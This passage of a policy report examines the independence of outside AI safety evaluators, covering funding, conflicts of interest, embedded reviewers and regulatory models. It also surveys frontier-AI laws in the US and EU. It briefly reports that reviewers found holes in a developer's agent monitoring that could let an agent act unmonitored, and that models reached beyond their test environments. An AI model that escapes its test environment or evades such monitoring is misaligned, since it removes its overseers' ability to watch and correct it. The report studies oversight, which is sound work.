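Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him orally that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang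 said the message to remaining staff was that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside groups.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside reviewers.

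Nobody outside the company can tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a reasonable confidentiality rule while trying to help a reviewer. Either way, if staff are unsure what they may tell reviewers, the cautious ones will say less than the rules allow.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut its ties with METR, but METR was among the four organisations it signed in November. However, all three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Anthropic's approach to staff conversations seems better for independent review. Its employees may tell METR anything outside a few listed categories, so they don't need to guess what is safe to say. OpenAI instead starts from a list of people the reviewers may talk to.

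### Who pays

METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, but developers have given it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. It needs this access to run tests, so it still depends on the companies' goodwill.

In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to offer payment to all its outside assessors, though some declined. OpenAI never made payment depend on the results. That protection is necessary, but a reviewer on a flat fee may still worry about whether the company will hire them again.

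Reviewers who refuse money from the companies they review need other funding. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces much of this funding to wealthy people who have invested in AI companies and whose charities support the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust an evaluator of oil companies that was funded this way. These links are evidence of overlapping interests, but they do not show that any donor influenced a finding, and Bak-Coleman's argument is more about funding structure and public trust than about anyone's conduct. Still, an evaluator that refuses a developer's fees but depends on donations from the developer's shareholders has only partly solved the problem of independence.

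### What happened when Gujarat changed the rules for auditors

The best evidence on how reviewers are selected and paid comes from pollution audits of factories. Gujarat, a state in western India, requires many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 plants.

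About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the experiment changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon after the auditor's visit, technicians from independent institutions measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

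Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the old rules, and not just a few dishonest auditors, caused much of the false reporting.

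The plants' pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. This modest average drop came mostly from the worst polluters.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. A reform that copied only central payment might achieve much less.

### What carries over to AI

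Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members and provide the initial funding. A shared fund would stop a company from rewarding or punishing its own reviewer through the fee. But the Forum is the developers' own association, so someone else would need to decide which reviewers get the money, or the companies would still be choosing their reviewers collectively.

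Random assignment is harder because it requires a supply of auditors who can do one another's work. Most trained technicians can measure particulates, but SecureBio's expertise is in biology and Goodfire's is in the internal workings of models, so neither could simply take over METR's work on misalignment. A lottery would often send the wrong people, but an outside body could match reviewers to companies by expertise. If the companies had no say in the choice, reviewers would not need to please a company to work there again, which was much of the point of the lottery.

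Back-checks need a measure that gives competent reviewers nearly the same result. If two technicians put a probe in the same chimney and get very different numbers, that suggests one of them made a mistake or lied. But two competent reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a model is misaligned, so back-checks would be far less useful for testing a judgement that overall risk is low. They could still improve reviews of compliance, where the claims are narrower. For example, if a reviewer reports that a company monitored all 150 runs in a sample, a second reviewer can draw another 150 from the same records and compare the results.

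Auditors in Gujarat wrote down false numbers, which is also cruder than any misconduct that has come to light among AI reviewers. METR's objections to Anthropic have become more severe over time, which is evidence against the idea that it is simply protecting its client. Bias in AI reviews is more likely to affect which questions a reviewer asks and how bluntly it writes, and a back-check would miss both. We therefore can't use the 80% fall in false reports to predict how much similar reforms would improve AI reviews.

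Finally, the Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, so the worst polluters had a reason to clean up once the auditors began reporting honest readings. More truthful reports about an AI company would have less effect if nobody with comparable power received them.

### How far embedded evaluators resemble bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Both kinds of reviewer work among the staff, use internal systems and try to find problems before they hurt the public.

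Bank examiners have much more power than the evaluators Amodei proposed. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, banking law expert Julie Andersen Hill explains that examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. The proposed evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill said that if an AI company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department, which a company can set up on its own.

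That goes a little too far in METR's case, because compliance departments do not publish criticism of their employer. Albert Ziegler leads the AI team at the security company XBOW, which tests unreleased models for the main developers. He agreed that evaluators have no veto but said they can record risks the developer missed and force it to make an informed decision before release. A company that releases a model after such a warning can't later claim it was unaware of the risk.

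Banks also do not invite their examiners and cannot make them leave. This may matter as much as the power to give orders, because it removes the fear of losing access that influenced METR and Redwood Research's report on Hugging Face. US banks pay for much of their supervision through compulsory fees to regulators, but a bank cannot withhold the fee because it dislikes an examiner's findings. In this respect, the system works somewhat like Gujarat's central pool.

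Governments could give AI reviewers some of the same standing by licensing them or guaranteeing their access in law. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) described draft European rules that would give the Commission, for its evaluations, access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. An evaluator with that legal right would not need to negotiate access with the developer.

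Even so, bank examiners are not perfectly independent. Hill noted that they have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them afterwards of having grown too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, which favours large firms over small competitors. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months may develop the same sympathies, and they have none of an examiner's powers to compensate.

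### Too few reviewers

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks are examined by teams that rotate staff and follow procedures established over decades. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents that employee-level access brings, and to leave some of them unread.

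Small teams can still find serious problems. METR and Redwood Research sent two people to test OpenAI's monitoring, and in three weeks they found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let an agent take hundreds of actions unmonitored. But a team of that size can't establish that there are no others. A regulator should therefore give more weight to the faults such a team reports than to the lack of reported faults in areas it had no time to examine.

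The companies' efforts to protect their secrets could make the shortage worse. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the restriction Reuters reported, a METR researcher embedded at one company could not work at the other at the same time, so METR would need a separate team for each. Such a rule would prevent some leaks but make it harder for any one person to compare how two developers handle the same risk.

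The shortage also makes it hard to keep reviewers and developers apart. Few people know how to assess a frontier model, and many of them learned at a company that builds one. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. A ban on such moves would exclude some of the best-qualified reviewers, but readers should at least be able to see when a reviewer has worked for a developer.

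### AEF-1 and its gaps

AEF-1, the main attempt at a common standard, sets minimum operating conditions for independent AI evaluations and includes a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published it on December 4, 2025. Under AEF-1, the company under review must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. METR used the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so an organisation that now assesses OpenAI also leads the body that defines independence for assessors.

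In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum added an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 200 researchers eventually signed. It goes further than AEF-1 in several respects. Under its conditions, evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. They should have the same access as highly privileged employees, and be able to speak privately with relevant staff and directly with the board. They should also have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that remains secure after an unflattering report.

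OpenAI's November agreements fall well short of this on access and on conversations with staff. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer. The letter allows exceptions to access only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, but Anthropic also withholds model architecture.

Bak-Coleman mainly objects that AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It misses someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. Scientific journals commonly consider a longer period. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Cunningham's earlier job at OpenAI did not appear in the checklist for the Frontier Risk Report.

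METR's recent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a more awkward case, because one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time and the checklist still recorded a "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks, which is how Bak-Coleman found out about them. The assessment was unwelcome to Anthropic on its most important point, since it helped persuade METR that the company might already have crossed a warning threshold. There is no sign that the job talks softened it. But readers should not have to work this out from the result, and an evaluator could leave the team when such talks begin.

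Investments raise a similar problem. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. Mowshowitz, citing The Information, notes that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire reportedly turned it down. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on related recommendations.

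METR's conflict-of-interest policy is broader than the AEF-1 checklist. Staff are to write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This test could cover a job offer, a recent employer or a friend at the company, but staff still have to guess what the outsider would think.

Better disclosure would fix most of these gaps cheaply, but it would do little about reviewers' hope of being invited back. Nearly every reviewer has that hope, so including it on a checklist wouldn't help distinguish one reviewer from another. In Gujarat, the plants no longer chose their auditors, so auditors didn't depend on them for repeat work.

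## Should governments rely on developers' own safety rules or set public standards?

The auditors in Gujarat measured pollution against limits the state set. Reviewers of AI companies usually have no public limit to apply, so they judge each developer against its own rules, which it can change. The four main positions on whether governments should accept this differ mostly in who writes the detailed rules and who checks that companies follow them.

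| Position | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation with outside audits | The company | The company, and an auditor it chooses | Very little |
| Enforced self-regulation | The company, with government approval | The company's compliance staff | Approve plans, audit the compliance staff, punish breaches |
| Regulatory markets | Private regulators with a government licence | The same private regulators | Set the required outcomes, license the regulators and test their results |
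| Government standards and review | A government agency | The agency, or independent auditors whom the law requires | Write and update the rules, and employ people who can test models |

### Self-regulation with outside audits

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Super intelligence is the administration's new official term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

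1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work as intended.
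4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

If a company uses software to monitor its AI agents, an internal team would try to get a misbehaving agent past the software, an outside evaluator would try separately, and the directors would hear if either succeeded. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

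An analysis in the National Law Review defends the general approach, arguing that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work. It adds that a duty to have effective, tested controls may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model. The board committee is useful because a company may have a strong financial reason to release a model quickly, even when its testers have found unresolved risks.

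The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the accord qualified support. It approves of letting companies choose their auditors without a government licensing scheme. Audits can reveal a faulty process before anyone gets hurt. If something does go wrong, they can help a court tell recklessness from an accident. Cato also thinks the promise has some force because the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking it.

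The main weakness is the phrase "operating as intended", which defines what the outside auditor checks, because the company decides what it intends. If the company designs its monitoring to catch only crude misbehaviour, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended without assessing whether it is adequate.

The accord also omits much of what would make an audit informative. As the National Law Review points out, it sets no qualifications for auditors, does not require anyone to publish their reports, and does not specify how the board committee should respond to a serious finding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common testing method, so two companies could pass after very different tests.

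Cato also argues that a new developer that never signed the accord would have no clear duty to follow it, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually apply to them. It is unclear who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a favourable audit protects the company from legal action. Cato worries that this vagueness leaves the executive branch free to punish companies with little justification. Light regulation may therefore give developers less certainty than they expect.

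The accord's supporters disagreed about whether it was enough. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Amodei called the accord only "a start".

### Company plans that the state enforces

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a way to use companies' expertise without relying on their goodwill. Each company would write safety rules suited to its circumstances. A government agency would approve them or send them back if they were too weak, and the public could comment. Breaking the approved rules would then be an offence. The company would pay for its own compliance staff, and government inspectors would mainly check that these staff were independent and tough enough.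 If managers overruled the compliance director, the director would have to tell the agency or face criminal charges.

Parts of this system already existed in US coal mining, where mine operators wrote their own plans for supporting the roof and the government approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for not following the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other prison sentence of this kind.

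Such a system might have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI would have had to submit its framework to a regulator before releasing the model, and the regulator could have sent back the ambiguous clause about long-range autonomy. Developers would also have needed approval to weaken existing commitments, which Zhu found they often did.

Rules for a single company can also be more precise than rules for a whole industry. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, give the example of laws that require "true and fair" accounts. The phrase is so vague that a company in court can easily find an eminent accountant to defend whatever it did. More detailed rules for every business would fit most of them poorly, but a bank and a small shop could each write precise rules for themselves.

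Braithwaite also addressed a concern that AI companies raise about disclosure. In 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began requiring drug-testing laboratories to have internal quality units. Industry argued that the units' staff would write less frankly if they knew the government would read their reports, and the FDA agreed not to ask for the reports routinely. Braithwaite suggested a compromise in which a company could keep its compliance reports secret only as long as it followed their advice. Under this rule, an AI developer's safety team could criticise a model in private, but the regulator would find out if managers released it against the team's recommendation.

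Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, examine a broader group of rules that require companies to plan for public goals such as safety. A government can instead specify what technology a company uses or what results it must achieve. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that planning rules can be effective when companies differ a lot and their results are hard to measure. Results are certainly hard to measure in frontier AI, but the developers may be less varied, since there are only a few and they train broadly similar models.

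Under planning rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, each meat and poultry plant must identify the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and plan what to do if a reading exceeds that limit. The department does not approve these plans in advance, but it can inspect the plant's records, take its own samples, and find the plant in violation if it ships contaminated food. An AI regulator could copy everything except the sampling, because there is no equivalent laboratory test for a dangerous AI model.

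One objection is that companies will write rules they can easily meet. Braithwaite admits that there is no satisfactory answer to this, because a company's lawyers will spend more time on the wording than any government employee will. Gallagher's criticism of Anthropic's compliance document for California suggests that the problem may even get worse when rules become enforceable. Enforced self-regulation therefore depends heavily on minimum standards for companies' plans, which Braithwaite expected legislatures to set.

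### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) want governments to decide what safety rules should achieve and private companies to work out how. They think governments lack the skill to write detailed technical rules for AI, but they object to leaving the details to industry standards bodies, which voters cannot hold to account. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be subject to such a system.

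A government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that could show their methods met it. Every car company would have to hire one and obey its requirements, but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because any regulator whose clients had too many accidents could lose its licence.

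Hadfield and Clark also describe how this might work for biological weapons. The government would announce a deadline for every frontier developer to hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would license companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The group would keep checking the companies' methods and make the requirement more specific as it learned. Hadfield and Clark expect private companies to develop better tests than a government agency would, because they could attract investment and pay engineers well.

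The difference between these two examples is a serious problem for applying the model to frontier AI. A government can count car accidents, but it can't wait for biological attacks to happen and count those, so the expert group would have to judge whether a red-teaming company's methods were good enough. That takes much of the technical skill that governments supposedly lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need more in-house experts.

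The market would also be very small. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between regulators is hard to sustain if there are only two or three companies to regulate. One advantage of the model is that a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but if there are only five developers, it could oversee them directly.

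With so few clients, private regulators would also have a strong reason to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark warn that these regulators might try to win business by helping companies cheat, and cite the credit rating agencies that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The law had shielded these agencies from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally oversaw them. Hadfield and Clark's main safeguard is a credible threat to revoke a regulator's licence. They also hope private regulators will report rivals that cheat.

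Private regulators would probably hire many of their experts from the companies they oversee. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making these regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the regulators' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest but worsen the shortage of reviewers. Regulatory markets look more promising for uses of AI such as hiring or banking, where there are many companies and a government can measure the results.

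### Standards and review by government

On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the US Senate asking for government-set safety standards that are "mandatory, binding, and enforceable". The signatories included AI safety groups, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They also wanted compulsory independent audits, more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

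The letter cites that summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers. It argues that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what they choose to disclose. Missing frameworks and weakened promises support this argument. Unlike the accord, a binding standard would also apply to developers that never signed anything.

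The coalition did not propose what the standards should require or name an agency to write them, and these are the hardest decisions. China has some of the most specific government rules. According to Hadfield and Clark, a Chinese standard for generative AI requires a developer to have at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. An inspector can easily check this, but a model could pass and still be able to break into computer systems. Hadfield and Clark add that nobody knows how the rules affect the quality and cost of AI systems.

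Governments could also review models themselves. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a plan for intelligence and cybersecurity officials to oversee the review of new models before release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objected that the officials might have no power to block a model and that company executives would help design the process. Private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to industry. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

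Hatheway would prefer a network of research institutes with their own computers and funding independent of AI companies. Governments would not have to run every test, just as the FDA sets the rules for clinical trials but drug companies conduct them. But the FDA needs experts who can tell a good trial from a bad one, and an AI regulator would need similar experts.

A government that writes the rules may also fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on AI. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders the same week. A company can legitimately propose a law, but officials who lack expertise may be tempted to start from the most detailed draft available.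 In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies met the government to clear up confusion about its rules for frontier models. Outsiders cannot read those rules, which makes capture harder to detect. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

Ayres and Braithwaite would reduce this danger by letting public-interest groups comment on a company's draft rules and, where feasible, join its inspection team. In AI, these groups would need access to some confidential information to do this well, so companies would probably resist.

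### What developers know and governments don't

Developers' best argument for writing their own rules is that they know the most about their systems. Braithwaite's interviews in the drug industry support this argument. At one American company's Australian subsidiary, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. One manager also occasionally slipped weak samples of a drug into the laboratory's work to see whether staff would report them. A government inspector had no legal power to do this.

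But companies create some of this advantage themselves. A drug company executive told Braithwaite that staff were to answer government inspectors' questions but volunteer nothing, while the company's own inspectors could ask anyone anything and expect an answer. OpenAI's restrictions on what its staff may discuss with outside reviewers have a similar effect. A government could reduce this advantage by giving reviewers a legal right to question employees.

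Knowing the most about a model also doesn't qualify a company to decide how much risk other people should bear. Hadfield and Clark contrast AI with the steam boilers that sometimes exploded on American riverboats. The Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for the boilers in 1836, and its work needed little democratic oversight because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. Everyone also agrees that AI should not cause a catastrophe, but people disagree about how much delay to accept to make one less likely, and engineers have no special authority to settle that disagreement.

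The argument that fixed rules age quickly is stronger. US law had long required inspectors in meat plants to examine and smell carcasses, a method the trade called "poke and sniff". It was poor at detecting microbes, which is partly why the Department of Agriculture introduced its planning rules. The method had become outdated, but the goal was still to keep contaminated meat off the market. Governments can reduce the problem by putting goals and duties in law and leaving methods to documents that are easier to change. Developers' own rules, by contrast, can change too fast for anyone to rely on.

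A shortage of government staff limits every approach that involves the state. Ayres and Braithwaite report that in the 1980s, the US government monitored only 1% or 2% of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year. No regulator will be able to watch everything an AI developer does, but approving safety plans may be manageable. US mine officials needed a couple of working days to approve most plans and up to 30 working days for an innovative one. An AI safety framework would take much longer, but there are so few that a small team of very good people could read them all.

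### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its work. For the 737 MAX, it authorised Boeing staff to check on its behalf that much of the design met federal safety standards. The government had written those standards, so this was not self-regulation in the accord's sense, but many of the people who decided whether Boeing had met them worked for Boeing.

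Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. During development, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA group that decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this, and Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the group. As a result, manuals and training materials for US airlines left out MCAS.

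The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's checks. Hadfield and Clark blame much of this on underfunding, and note that government inspectors had repeatedly reported the FAA's weak oversight before the crashes.

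The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months and resumed issuing the final safety certificate for each new one itself. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for their managers to interfere with them. Congress also barred the FAA from delegating certain checks on critical systems until the FAA has tested the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing's reorganisation was an improvement but still left room for retaliation against these employees.

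The case is a warning about delegation, but the FAA had also relied on manufacturers' staff during decades in which flying became much safer. The case also shows that binding standards are not enough if the regulator doesn't understand what it is approving. AI regulators are in a weaker position than the FAA was because they have less experience.

The FAA group had an outdated description of MCAS, and a reviewer of an AI model could easily end up in the same position if the developer gave the model new tools or removed a safeguard after the review began. The most useful lesson for AI is that developers should have to report such changes before anyone relies on the result, whoever does the review. An independent private regulator would have been under less pressure from Boeing's managers, but it could have been deceived in the same way.

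### Combining the positions

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that governments should combine self-regulation with strict rules. A government should start with self-regulation and make clear that it will move to enforced self-regulation, and then to detailed commands, if companies abuse its trust. The threat gives companies a reason to make the lighter approach work. Enforcement should escalate in the same way, from persuasion and warning letters to fines, prosecution and eventually the loss of a licence.

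The smaller penalties matter because a regulator that has only an extreme penalty may never use it. A government whose only option was to ban a frontier model would hesitate to do so over a late report, especially if hospitals, banks and its own agencies used the model. The developer would know this and could ignore the threat. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 96 Australian regulators in which some of the agencies with the greatest powers hardly ever used them, but the study could not measure whether those agencies achieved better results.

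Escalation is also risky when the first failure could be a catastrophe. It works well for coal dust or accounting, where a regulator can see misconduct and respond. With frontier AI, a government that waited for self-regulation to fail might not find out until it was too late to prevent the harm. Braithwaite himself thought that voluntary self-regulation was best for areas where the public had little at stake, and that elsewhere it should only supplement government control. On this reasoning, governments should start above the bottom level for the most capable models and leave weaker ones to self-regulation.

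The government could also combine the positions by writing default rules that apply unless it approves a company's own plan. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest making the defaults strict where the people they protect have little power, so that the company must explain why its plan is good enough. Default rules would also address two of Cato's concerns about the accord. A new developer that had signed nothing would still have rules to follow, and a small one could use the defaults without the expense of writing its own plan.

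Voluntary commitments would still be useful. Braithwaite argues in a later web page, *Responsive Regulation*, that industry leaders can raise standards through self-regulation and then bring lagging companies closer to those standards. Governments can then make the best of these practices a minimum for everyone, as they have begun to do with safety frameworks.

The accord's four layers would fit into any of these systems. A government could keep the internal controls, the internal team and the board committee, and add a public standard for the auditor to apply. The auditor would then judge whether the controls are good enough, rather than whether they work as the company intended. Licensing the auditors would be harder to reconcile with Cato's position, since Cato supports the accord partly because it avoids licences. The coalition's letter is more flexible, because a company could still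 write its own detailed plan as long as the government set the standard and required an independent audit.

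## What do current laws and bills require, and how is a broken promise punished?

As of December 2026, two of the four main laws on frontier AI safety in the United States and Europe are in force: California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has only pending bills, and the accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes.

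| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
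| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of training data; under the Code of Practice, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| Who checks | The attorney general; no compulsory audit | A new state office and the attorney general; no compulsory audit | An independent auditor every year, and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
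| Main violations | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | Missing reports and false statements, among others | The same as California, plus failing to get an audit | Breaking the Act's duties, or refusing information or access |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

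### Breaking one's own rules

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework breaks the law, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. The Midas Project could therefore call the release of GPT-5.3-Codex illegal as well as a broken promise. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

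California and Illinois define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few listed ways, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths. A company could therefore follow a framework based on its own definition and still overlook dangers that the law covers.

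Under SB 53, nobody has to audit the developer, so the attorney general has to learn of a breach from public documents, incident reports or employees. The law punishes a developer for breaking a promise in its framework, but the developer may weaken or withdraw the promise at any time before breaking it, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

The EU relies less on what companies choose to promise. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice details how to do this, and a provider that doesn't sign it must show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other adequate way. A signatory that departs from the Code therefore doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest evidence of compliance.

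The AI Office can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Code, companies send the office their full frameworks and model reports, but the public may get only summaries. So the EU's regulator can see more than California's, but outside researchers in Europe may see little more than anyone else.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety.

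The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially" complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, failing to get the audit is a violation that can cost a developer $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. They suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one.

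The audit covers compliance but not adequacy, and the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat once did. Still, an auditor who must sign a public report about a named company has more to lose if the report is false than a consultant whose report stays private.

New York's bill once contained a similar clause. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes its removal to months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence. The center supports compulsory audits, and its short account does not establish which argument led to the removal. The industry groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued on record in Illinois that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, endorsed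 the Illinois bill.

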